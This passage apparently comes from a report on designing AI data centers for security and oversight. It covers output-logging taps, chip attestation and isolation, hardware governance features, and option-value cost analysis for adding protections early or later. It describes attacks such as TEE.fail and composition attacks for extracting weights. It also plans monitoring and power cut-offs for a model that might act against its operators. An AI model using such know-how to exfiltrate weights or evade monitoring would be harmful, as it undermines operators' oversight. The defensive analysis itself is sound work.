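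The reruns require the questions and answers, along with details such as the software version, the random seeds and which requests the chips processed together. An operator who doesn't log these details from the start may be unable to prove that they reported past work honestly.

The gateway is still a design. A software simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 15,000 times too slow for the outside traffic of a 200,000-GPU site. The speed problem is probably solvable, because the German stock exchange already records trading traffic with dozens of fast hardware taps, and Cankaya estimates that the parts for a large site would cost under $1 million even with 100 times the expected traffic. Making sure that all data passes through the gateway is harder. The gateway proves little if data can leave another way, and nobody has yet built the retrofitted enclosures that MIRI proposes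 for closing those other routes.

An existing site could therefore probably get usable taps on its outside links and, with more work, on its storage network. Links inside the racks are harder to check, and SL5 may add to the difficulty, because Thiergart and colleagues require chips to encrypt what they send each other. A tap would then record only encrypted data. The operator could hand over the keys later for use in the secure cluster, unless the chips never release them. A builder who wants both SL5 and outside inspection should raise this conflict with the chip supplier before ordering.

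### New targets and trade secrets

Taps and logs create a security risk because they collect a company's most sensitive traffic in a few places. Hashes largely avoid the need to show secrets to inspectors, but the operator still has to keep the originals for as long as the agreement requires. At 100 terabytes a day, that archive would hold about 37 petabytes of the model's answers after a year. A thief could use the answers to train an imitation of the model, and many would contain customers' private information.

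A company's own monitoring is more exposed because the monitoring machines have to read the actual text, since software can't detect a dangerous plan from a hash. These machines belong inside the protected boundary, under the same access rules as the weights, and the company should delete text it no longer needs. An inspection agreement that requires long retention would conflict with deleting that text, so negotiators should limit how long companies must keep the original text.

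The taps themselves are less worrying. A passive splitter can't alter traffic, but a spy could attach a recorder to its spare output, so the panels need locks and seals. A gateway that intercepts traffic is riskier because a fault could disconnect customers, so it needs a backup. These risks aren't a reason to leave out space for taps, since an empty panel collects no data.

### What to put in the drawings

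The classes below assume a building that may later host a model capable of acting against its operators.

| Feature | Class | What the builder does now |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside links | Readiness provision | Leave space and power where the cables enter |
| Taps on storage and optical chip links | Readiness provision | Lay single-mode fiber through panels a crew can reach |
| Taps on copper links | Wait for the next chips | Ask suppliers for a monitoring output |
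| Rack power meters | Install at construction | Put them in the permanent power feeds |
| Log store and monitoring machines | Readiness provision | Reserve a locked room with separate power and cooling |
| Separate management network | Install at construction | Give it its own cables and switches |
| Power cut-off for each hall | Install at construction | Put hand-operated breakers after the batteries |
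| Network cut-off | Wait | Nothing, if all outside links share one room |
| Inspectors' cameras | Wait | Nothing |
| Monitoring and scheduling software | Wait | Nothing |

Installing a separate management network during construction is the most debatable choice, because a crew could run new cables when it next replaces the servers. Until then, the workload would share switches with the equipment that controls it. Eleven ordinary 48-port switches would connect the controllers of all 500 servers in the 10-megawatt facility, and they would cost very little compared with the $190 million of servers. The case for installing the power cut-off during construction is clearer, because electricians who add breakers later have to shut down the circuits that feed the hall.

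## Security and governance features in the chips

Some protections for a model have to be built into the AI chips. For example, a chip can keep the weights encrypted until they reach its memory, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the server can't read them. Some governments also want chips whose location can be verified, or that stop working without permission. An owner can't add most of these features once the manufacturer has finished the design, but can choose different chips whenever the servers are due for replacement.

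### Why chips follow a different clock

Engineers begin designing a chip by choosing its architecture, or what its main circuits will do. They turn that plan into a detailed layout and send it to a factory, which needs months to make and test the first chips. Changing a circuit after that means repeating much of the work. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip makers during the architecture phase, because security features take years to develop and customers can't influence the design afterward.

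Suppose a data center's owner must agree on chip features three years before delivery and replaces the chips every four years. If the building opens in 2028, the deadline for its first chips was 2025, and later deadlines fall in 2029, 2033, 2037 and 2041. An owner who misses a feature can get it in a later set of chips, but only after several years, and only by asking for it long before the need is obvious.

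On the same assumption, a chip maker that acted on the SL5 draft as soon as it appeared in March 2026 would deliver chips in 2029, at the end of the task force's target window. The draft lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

An owner can shorten the wait by replacing some chips early, if somebody already sells chips with the missing feature. Servers in the 10-megawatt facility described earlier cost about $380,000 each, so replacing 50 of them halfway through a four-year life would mean writing off about $9.5 million, which is affordable for one protected hall.

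Firmware updates and tamper-evident enclosures are partial substitutes that can arrive sooner, but neither can add a circuit that the chip lacks. Firmware is the software stored on a chip that runs its basic functions, and the manufacturer can update it after delivery. A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it.

### How a chip proves what it is running

A hardware root of trust is a small protected circuit that checks everything else on the chip. Attestation uses it to prove to an outside computer which chip this is and which software it has loaded. Together they work roughly like this:

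1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes two keys in the chip. One is a secret identity key, unique to that chip. The other is a public key for checking the manufacturer's signature on firmware.
2. When the chip powers on, a tiny unchangeable program checks the signature on the firmware. If the signature is wrong, the chip doesn't start, even if an intruder has full control of the server around it.
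3. The chip records a hash of each piece of software it loads.
4. An outside computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the hashes, using a key that its identity key vouches for. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't replay an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. Only then does it release the key that decrypts the weights.

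Thiergart and colleagues also want chips to check one another in this way before they exchange data, without relying on the servers that contain them.

Attestation shows which software a chip loaded, but not whether that software is safe, so a signed program with a serious flaw still passes. Standards for GPUs are also at an early stage. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, sets out three layers of evidence, but its part on AI chips is guidance rather than a requirement. For the root of trust, buyers can at least cite the *Hardware-Based Root of Trust Specification* (2026) from ETSI, a European standards body.

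### Keeping the server, the cables and visitors out

Each AI chip gets its data from a host computer, the ordinary processor in the same server. The host can usually read the chip's memory directly, which is convenient and fast but also lets someone who takes over the host copy the model's weights.

Memory isolation prevents the host from reading unencrypted data in the chip's memory. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip cuts off the host's access before decrypting it. After the calculation, the chip encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. The SL5 draft requires the chip itself to control this sequence, so that even an administrator with full rights on the host can't override it.

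The data passing between chips can include pieces of the weights, so the draft also requires encryption on every link between chips. A chip needs this in addition to the encryption that keeps data from the host. Link encryption has to work in hardware because the traffic is too fast for ordinary software.

Even with these protections, data is unencrypted while the chip computes with it. Someone with physical access might open the chip's package and probe the circuits or memory. Tamper protection detects such an attempt, and the chip can respond by erasing its keys. Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement for tamper protection to design and manufacture, because anyone who can alter a chip at those stages can install a back door that bypasses every other protection.

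A chip's power use and radio emissions can reveal an encryption key, so an attacker may not need to open the chip. IAPS judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers have trouble checking this because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

### What current chips lack

The SL5 draft identifies three gaps in commercial chips as of March 2026.

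Memory isolation and code checking in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips both rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the host server's main processor. If that area fails, the GPU's defenses may fail too. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated this with an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to the server and equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory, extracted keys, and used them to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection as well.

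Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about hackers, but not for an owner whose data center must be designed to withstand a bribed technician.

The third gap is the composition attack, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. Suppose a chip is allowed to copy data within its memory and to send out answers. A hostile host could have it copy some weights into the space reserved for answers and then send them out, with a valid signature on every step.

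Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, is a possible fix for the first and third gaps. It leaves the main processor out of the trusted system and has firmware check that operations run in an approved order. An owner who can't wait for a manufacturer to build something similar can use fused kernels, which combine many operations into one program so that the main processor can't reorder them. Engineers then have to verify each program, and they lose some freedom to experiment.

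Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA platform that follows Blackwell, makes some progress. NVIDIA said in its January 2026 announcement that the platform protects data across the processors, the GPUs and the links between them in a 72-GPU rack, which should help against someone who intercepts traffic inside the rack. But the GPU still depends on the main processor, and expanding the protected area doesn't by itself stop physical or composition attacks. A buyer should ask about each gap separately, because a manufacturer could put "confidential computing" on a product sheet after closing any number of them.

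| Feature | Fixed in the silicon | What an owner can do before the next chips |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | The identity key and first check | Use what the chip has, and update the approved list |
| Memory isolation | The circuit that blocks the host | Run only signed software on the host |
| Encrypted links | The encryption circuits | Put the linked chips in one locked, shielded rack |
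| Tamper protection | Sensors and key erasure | Add a tamper-evident enclosure and guards |
| Defense against composition attacks | Little, if firmware can check the order of operations | Use fused kernels |

### Cryptography that the owner can replace

Keys and algorithms fixed in a chip have to stay secure for as long as the chip runs. If designers settled a chip's features in 2025, it could arrive in 2028 and still be running in 2034.

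On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding and said it concerns algorithms now in use. Outsiders can't yet tell whether any AI chip depends on the affected algorithms.

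A chip's root of trust uses a fixed algorithm to decide which firmware updates are genuine. If an attacker learned to forge the manufacturer's signature, the chip would accept the attacker's firmware. Firmware also carries out memory isolation and attestation, so the attacker could turn those off. An update can replace a weak algorithm in ordinary software, but it couldn't fix this one, because the chip's fixed check would go on accepting forgeries.

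A replacement path therefore has to exist in the silicon before anyone needs it. It would include:

- Two signatures on all firmware, from algorithms that rest on different mathematics, with the chip requiring both. If it accepted either one, an attacker would only have to break the weaker.
- Spare slots for new keys, and a way to retire old keys permanently.
- Enough memory for larger signatures. ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum standard, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, while the older types in wide use mostly take between 64 and 512.
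- As little as possible in the unchangeable first program, so that firmware can supply the algorithms for attestation and for agreeing on encryption keys.

Replaceable keys create a risk, because whoever can install a new key can take over the chip. Requiring approval from both the manufacturer and the owner would reduce this risk. A chip whose keys can't be replaced is still worse, because if its algorithm fails, the owner has to remove the chip from protected work, even if it has years of use left.

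### Checking where a chip is

The features above protect an operator from intruders. Governance features let someone else, usually a government or the manufacturer, check or limit what the operator does. Most of the interest in these features comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and have led to large-scale smuggling.

Location verification has made the most progress. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its identity key, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

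maximum distance = 150 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near a landmark. A late reply, however, could mean that the chip was smuggled or just that the network was congested.

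GPS would be a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Another method has neighboring machines regularly confirm that they are still together, without revealing exactly where they are. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, an engineer said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

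A firmware update can add ping-based location checks later if the chip already has a protected identity key. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Location checks also depend on tamper protection, because a smuggler who extracted the key could ship the chip to China and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the pings.

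*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious. It finds that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the system's serious limitations have received too little attention. CSET still considers pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the strongest approach available, ahead of inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Its view of the total cost is more convincing than the $1 million estimate, since a working system needs inspectors and someone to track where every chip should be.

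### NVIDIA's tool and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, and on November 30, 2026 it said it would make the tool mandatory for non-US "neoclouds," companies that rent out GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the tool combines data from the servers with communication delays.

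The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is enough to show that location checks work outside a laboratory. But NVIDIA expects to install about 15 times as many in the first 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike alone. Wide use also does not show that the tool can withstand a determined smuggler.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists possible methods, including audits at the customer's site, certification by a US company that controls the chips, pings from a landmark (a computer at a known location), and other methods that the department approves.

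The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In mid-November negotiators were still working on its place in the defense bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected a final text in December.

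The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Designing a chip takes much longer than a year, so the first round would rely on firmware and inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, which would give a cheat time to move the evidence. The department could fix that in its rules.

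Neither NVIDIA's requirement nor the Act would apply to a data center in Ohio. They could still affect which chips its owner can buy, because a manufacturer that writes location firmware for exported chips may well ship it on every chip. An owner abroad who wants both isolation and compliance would need the audit option, because an air-gapped hall can't respond to pings from outside.

### Licenses that expire and limits on linking chips

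A chip with an expiring license works normally until a set date or amount of use, then slows down or stops unless it receives a new license with a valid signature. A smuggled or stolen chip would work normally for at most one license period. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act doesn't require this.

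Firmware could provide a basic version of licensing on chips that already check signatures when they start. A strong version needs a counter in the silicon that nobody can turn back. Without it, a thief could keep resetting the chip to a date when its license was valid. An air-gapped site could receive its licenses on a drive or through a one-way link.

The main danger is that licenses fail to arrive. An idle 1-gigawatt site loses $13 million a day, so a week without valid licenses would cost about $91 million. If the owner renews every license 30 days before it expires, the issuing office can be out of action for almost a month before any chip stops.

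A limit on linking many chips lets a customer run models on small groups of chips but makes it hard to combine thousands for training. Each chip might exchange fast traffic only with an approved list of other chips, and send everything else through a slow connection. If traffic between groups can't exceed 1 gigabit a second, one exchange of 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours, which is far too slow for ordinary training.

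No government has put such a limit into force. *U.S. Export Plan Ties 200,000+ AI Chip Shipments to Data Center Investments*, a short item on an investment site, describes a draft US plan that could require exporters to use software controls against large clusters, but this is thin evidence. A customer who controls the host could probably get around a software-only limit. The chip itself could enforce the limit better. A sealed device added later could also restrict the cables between racks, but not the links inside each rack.

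These limits also weaken with time. If better methods reduce the computation needed for a given model sixfold each year, then after two years 10,000 chips can do what would have taken 360,000 at the start. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges. A limit fixed in the hardware three years before delivery would probably be wrong when the chips arrived.

### Hardware whose rules can change

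Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposed answer to that problem. The manufacturer would build the ability to enforce rules into the hardware, and the parties to an agreement could change the rules later. One version of the rules might require permission for training runs above a certain size, and the next might raise that threshold or replace it with a safety test.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two main parts: a guarantee processor that checks whether the chip's work follows the current rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from tampering. In the most robust design, called an interlock, the guarantee processor sits in the path of the chip's data. It can then block forbidden work without anyone having to trust the AI chip's internals, whose design may be secret.

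The network interface controller, which connects a server to the network, is a promising place for the interlock. It is often a separate part, so a crew might replace it without replacing the far more expensive GPUs. But chips in the same rack often exchange data over direct links that bypass the controller. An interlock in the controller could therefore limit a training run across many racks, but it would not limit a smaller job within one rack.

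The FlexHEG proposal compares options ranging from software changes to custom hardware, and those that are faster to deploy are generally less secure. As of December 2026, FlexHEG is still a set of designs, so builders can't order it. For now, it makes sense to leave room in the racks for a replacement network component and a sealed case.

| Feature | Maturity in December 2026 | Can firmware supply it later? | Can a tamper-evident enclosure help later? |
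|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | In commercial use | Yes, if the chip has a protected identity key | Yes, by protecting the key |
| Expiring license | Proposal | A basic version | A little, by exposing attempts to reset the chip |
| Limit on linking chips | Proposal | A version that the host may bypass | Yes, around a device that limits cables between racks |
| FlexHEG | Design | A weak version | Yes, with a new network component |

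An enclosure protects a chip only from the day it is fitted. If the chip has already spent two years in an open rack, an inspector can't be sure that nobody extracted its keys during that time.

### Objections from manufacturers and owners

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to the report. Eighteen days later, NVIDIA required many customers to use its own tracking tool, so location checks are feasible in some form.

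That reply doesn't apply to features that need new circuits, which could also be expensive. A 1 percent increase in the price of the first 1.5 million GPUs at PORTS-Pike would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion. An owner could spend less by buying chips with these features for only one hall, but a manufacturer may not want to make a separate design for so few chips.

Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking would burden trusted US firms, create new vulnerabilities and do little to stop Chinese developers. Hoefer would prefer closer checks on customers and resellers and better monitoring of cloud services. Those are good ideas, but they work better when officials can find out which shipments have gone missing, and CSET values location checks mainly because they provide such leads.

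Owners also worry about surveillance. A ping reveals only the approximate distance to a chip and none of the data on it. General monitoring software is more intrusive, because a record of how heavily each chip is used could reveal to a competitor when a company is training a new model. Keeping location checks separate from performance data addresses this concern. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA has such a conflict because it sells the chips that its own tool checks.

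Remote disablement is the most serious worry. A hostile state that obtained the signing key, or a government in a trade dispute, could shut down hospitals and banks along with data centers. NVIDIA wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, says the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a set area. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says an earlier draft of the bill put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

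This answers the objection to the Act, but not the objection to expiring licenses or FlexHEG, which work only if they can stop a chip. Splitting the signing key among several parties would help, as would slowing a chip gradually so that its owner has time to appeal. A domestic owner has less need to disable chips remotely, because hand-operated breakers can stop every chip in the hall without creating a switch that a foreign government might gain access to.

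New functions also add code that may contain flaws. A location check adds little code, since it reuses the key and signature that attestation already needs. According to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. A guarantee processor that can inspect and block all of a chip's traffic is a much more attractive target. Manufacturers should let independent researchers attack it before anyone installs it in a hall that holds a dangerous model.

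## Calculating what an early feature is worth

An owner deciding whether to shield a room now or leave space to do it later has to compare a certain cost today with a larger cost that may never come. The comparison needs only a few numbers, though some are hard to estimate.

### The basic rule

Suppose a feature costs C to install during construction, including the cost of any delay to the opening. If the builder leaves it out, there is a probability p that the owner will need it after t years. The owner would then pay R for the retrofit, lose D while the facility stands idle, and face an expected harm H from running a dangerous model unprotected until the work is finished. Installing the feature now is cheaper if:

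C < p × (R + D + H) / (1 + r)^t

The division at the end discounts later spending, and r is the yearly return the owner could earn on the money in the meantime. At 10 percent, $1 set aside today covers a bill of $1.46 due in four years. A feature that costs $10 million to install now or $100 million to add in four years, all costs included, is therefore worth installing now if the owner is more than about 15 percent likely to need it.

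H is zero if the operator respects the hosting limit, but D should include the cost of doing without the model in the meantime. H also depends on who calculates it because, as IAPS points out, private firms don't bear the full cost of a breach.

### Two option values that pull in opposite directions

Option value is what it is worth today to be able to choose later, once more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable the wild land will prove to be. Development is irreversible, while preserving the land for now leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. If A is the later benefit of developing the land and B the later benefit of preserving it, then:

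option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E means the average over all possible futures. The first term is the average value for someone who waits, learns A and B, and picks the larger. The second is the average value for someone who has to pick today, knowing only the averages of A and B. Suppose development is certain to be worth 60, and preservation is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Someone who picks today chooses development and gets 60, because preservation averages only 50. Someone who waits gets 100 half the time and 60 otherwise, an average of 80, so the option to wait is worth 20.

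A builder who pours an ordinary floor where a shielded room might later go is like the land developer, because adding the room afterward becomes impossible or very expensive. The value of keeping that option open favors spending something now.

The other option value favors waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain it in a 1994 book about investments that a company can't undo. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. The right to wait is therefore worth $86, which a company gives up if it builds now, even though doing so looks profitable.

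In the same example, though, a company should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting a year would outweigh the benefit of learning more first. Pindyck adds that some companies can't wait, for example because a rival is about to enter the market. Spending on shielding is like spending on the factory, because the owner can't recover the money if no dangerous model ever arrives.

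Fisher shows that the two theories lead to the same equation. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work that treats them as related but distinct. In both theories, the option has value only if the decision-maker learns something useful in time. If an owner postpones shielding but never tests the models in the building, waiting only delays the expense.

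Environmental economists have studied cases where both the damage and the spending are irreversible. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, irreversible pollution is a reason to act sooner, and irreversible spending is a reason to wait. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the spending effect is often larger. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for data centers. The environmental result may not apply to data centers, because the theft of model weights is a sudden and permanent loss, while most pollution builds up gradually.

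Option values also vary a great deal. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, having a year to learn more was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Owners should therefore calculate the option value for their own building rather than treat "keeping options open" as a sufficient argument.

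The basic rule already includes the value of waiting, because the owner pays the later price only if the need arises. Suppose a feature costs $717 million now or $1 billion later, after discounting, and the chance of needing it is 50 percent. Waiting costs $500 million on average, so it is the better choice even though the later price is higher.

### The parking garage with strong columns

A third choice is to pay a little now so that the later work costs less. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) gives the standard worked example, a parking garage loosely based on a real development at Bluewater in England.

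Each level of the garage holds 200 cars. Forecast demand is 750 spaces at opening and about 1,700 after 20 years. Each occupied space earns $10,000 a year, and each space costs $2,000 a year to run, occupied or not. Construction costs $16,000 a space, and more on the upper levels. The discount rate is 12 percent.

If the forecast is right, a six-level garage is best, with a net value of $6.24 million. But demand could be 50 percent higher or lower than the forecast. De Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 possible futures and found that the six-level garage was worth only $2.87 million on average, because the owner loses heavily on empty levels when demand is low but can't earn more from a full garage when demand is high. A five-level garage was worth slightly more, at $2.94 million.

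The next design was a four-level garage with footings and columns strong enough to hold more levels. The extra strength added 5 percent to the initial construction cost. In the simulation, the owner added a level whenever demand had exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| Result, $ millions | Six levels | Four levels with strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial construction | 22.74 | 14.48 |
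| Average net value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Near-worst outcome | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Near-best outcome | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The flexible design was worth $2.25 million more than the six-level one, after subtracting the roughly $700,000 construction cost of the strong columns.

Later stages can also use newer technology. De Neufville and colleagues mention the bridge over the mouth of the Tagus in Portugal, which the government made strong enough to carry trains one day. The extra strength added considerably to the cost of steel and construction. Many years later, designers could connect the bridge to an urban railway that hadn't existed when the bridge was built.

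Data center builders already buy this kind of flexibility for commercial reasons. Stojkovic and colleagues give the example of letting more racks share one pool of power, which costs more to build but makes it easier to install different servers later.

The garage is an easier case than a data center because its owner can count cars every day and see when another level is needed, and building it late loses only some parking fees. A data center operator may not notice that a model has become dangerous and may lose the weights before the work is finished.

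### What a delay costs

To apply the rule to a data center, the owner needs to estimate the cost of delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center over 12 years. It estimates that opening a year late would cost a US facility about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its total value of roughly $10 billion. That is more than the $441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

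Most of this loss comes from discounting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a rate of about 6 percent after inflation, so delaying $10 billion of value by a year loses about $566 million. They add that an AI developer that gets its chips running late may also fall behind in building the next model, a loss that is harder to price.

The estimate is approximate because it rests on public data and an assumed rental price of $10 an hour for each chip. The model also discounts by whole years, which distorts the figures for short delays. A three-month delay costs $178 million, which is more per month than the one-year delay. But the conclusion for security is fairly robust, since a month of delay would cost more than many physical protections even if the estimate were halved.

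### A one-gigawatt example

The illustrative example below assumes that a year's delay costs a round $500 million at a 100-megawatt site. Multiplying by ten for a 1-gigawatt site gives $5 billion a year, or about $417 million a month. The other costs and durations are invented, because nobody has published real ones. The example also assumes that the feature, if it is ever needed, is needed after four years, and it uses a 10 percent discount rate.

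- **Full installation:** the builder installs every protection at the start. This costs $300 million and delays the opening by one month, for a total of $717 million.
- **Plain design:** the builder does nothing now. A retrofit costs $900 million and stops the site for nine months, which comes to $4.65 billion, or $3.18 billion in today's money.
- **Readiness provision:** the builder spends $60 million now on space, conduit and structural strength. A retrofit then costs $400 million and stops the site for two months, which comes to $1.23 billion, or $842 million in today's money.

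With p as the probability of need, the average costs in millions of dollars are 717 for full installation, 3,176 × p for the plain design, and 60 + 842 × p for the readiness provision. Setting them equal in pairs gives three break-even probabilities:

- Full installation beats the plain design if p is above 717 / 3,176, or about 23 percent.
- The readiness provision beats the plain design if p is above 60 / (3,176 − 842), or about 2.6 percent.
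- Full installation beats the readiness provision if p is above (717 − 60) / 842, or about 78 percent.

| Probability of need | Plain design | Readiness provision | Full installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **$64 million** | $77 million | $717 million |
| 20% | $635 million | **$228 million** | $717 million |
| 60% | $1,906 million | **$565 million** | $717 million |
| 90% | $2,858 million | $818 million | **$717 million** |

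The readiness provision is cheapest over the whole range of 20 to 60 percent in the sample design basis.

A readiness provision is worth most when the plain design and full installation cost about the same and the choice between them is hard. This happens at a probability of 23 percent, where the provision saves roughly $467 million compared with either. At 2 percent, it wastes $13 million.

The provision also makes forecasts less important. If the need has a 50 percent chance of arising, a perfect forecast before construction would save the owner an average of $358 million without the provision and $123 million with it. An owner who can't get a trustworthy forecast should therefore be more willing to pay for space and conduit.

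### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new break-even probabilities. "Never" means that full installation costs more even if the need is certain.

| Changed assumption | Full beats plain above | Readiness beats plain above | Full beats readiness above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 2.6% | 78% |
| Full installation causes no delay | 9% | 2.6% | 28% |
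| Full installation causes three months' delay | 49% | 2.6% | Never |
| An idle month costs $1 billion once the site is running | 11% | 1.2% | 40% |
| An idle month costs $2 billion once the site is running | 6% | 0.6% | 22% |
| The need comes after two years | 19% | 2.1% | 64% |
| The need comes after eight years | 33% | 3.8% | Never |
| The discount rate is 6 percent | 19% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Crews work during a chip replacement, so plain outages fall to three months and prepared ones to zero | 49% | 5.0% | Never |

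In every row, a probability of 5 percent or less is enough for the readiness provision to beat the plain design. The choice between preparing and installing varies much more between rows and depends mainly on time.

The one-month delay accounts for more than half the cost of full installation. If the builder can fit the protections while waiting for a transformer or a grid connection, the month costs nothing and full installation becomes attractive at 28 percent. The security engineer should identify which protections would delay the opening, and the builder should order those first, because one shielded door that arrives late could cost more than all the other shielding.

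The cost of an idle month after opening is the other big uncertainty. The $417 million is based on a delay before opening, which mostly postpones revenue. During an outage, installed chips keep aging, so the owner loses the revenue for good. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, which would be about $2 billion a month for a gigawatt. Older chips earn less, so $1 billion may be more realistic just before the chips are replaced.

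Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a 1-gigawatt AI data center at about $8.5 billion a year, or roughly $700 million a month, and most of that continues while the site is idle. The figure ranges from $7 billion to $13 billion a year, depending on how long the chips last. The base example therefore probably understates the cost of an unplanned outage, but it is about right for one that the owner can schedule between two generations of chips.

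The example also leaves out the harm from theft. Suppose a site that runs a dangerous model without protection has a 10 percent chance each year of a theft that does $20 billion of harm, or an expected $2 billion a year. If the model runs unprotected for a year before a plain retrofit begins, but only three months before a prepared one, the threshold above which full installation beats readiness falls from 78 percent to 55 percent.

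Missed warnings matter even more. Suppose the operator fails to recognize the need for protection one time in five and suffers the $20 billion theft each time. If full installation would have prevented those thefts, it is a better choice than readiness when the chance of needing the protection is above 19 percent. Walls and shielding work even if nobody has noticed that the model is dangerous, while a readiness provision does nothing until somebody decides to use it. An owner who doubts the operator's testing should therefore install more at the start.

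### When no retrofit is possible

Some features, such as supervision of a concrete pour, cannot be added later. If the builder skips them, the operator must either keep the dangerous model out of the building or run it there and accept the risk.

If the whole $717 million package were impossible to add later, the owner would have to compare its cost with the loss from not having it. Full installation would pay off if that loss, in four years' time, exceeded about $10.5 billion at a 10 percent probability of need, or $2.1 billion at 50 percent.

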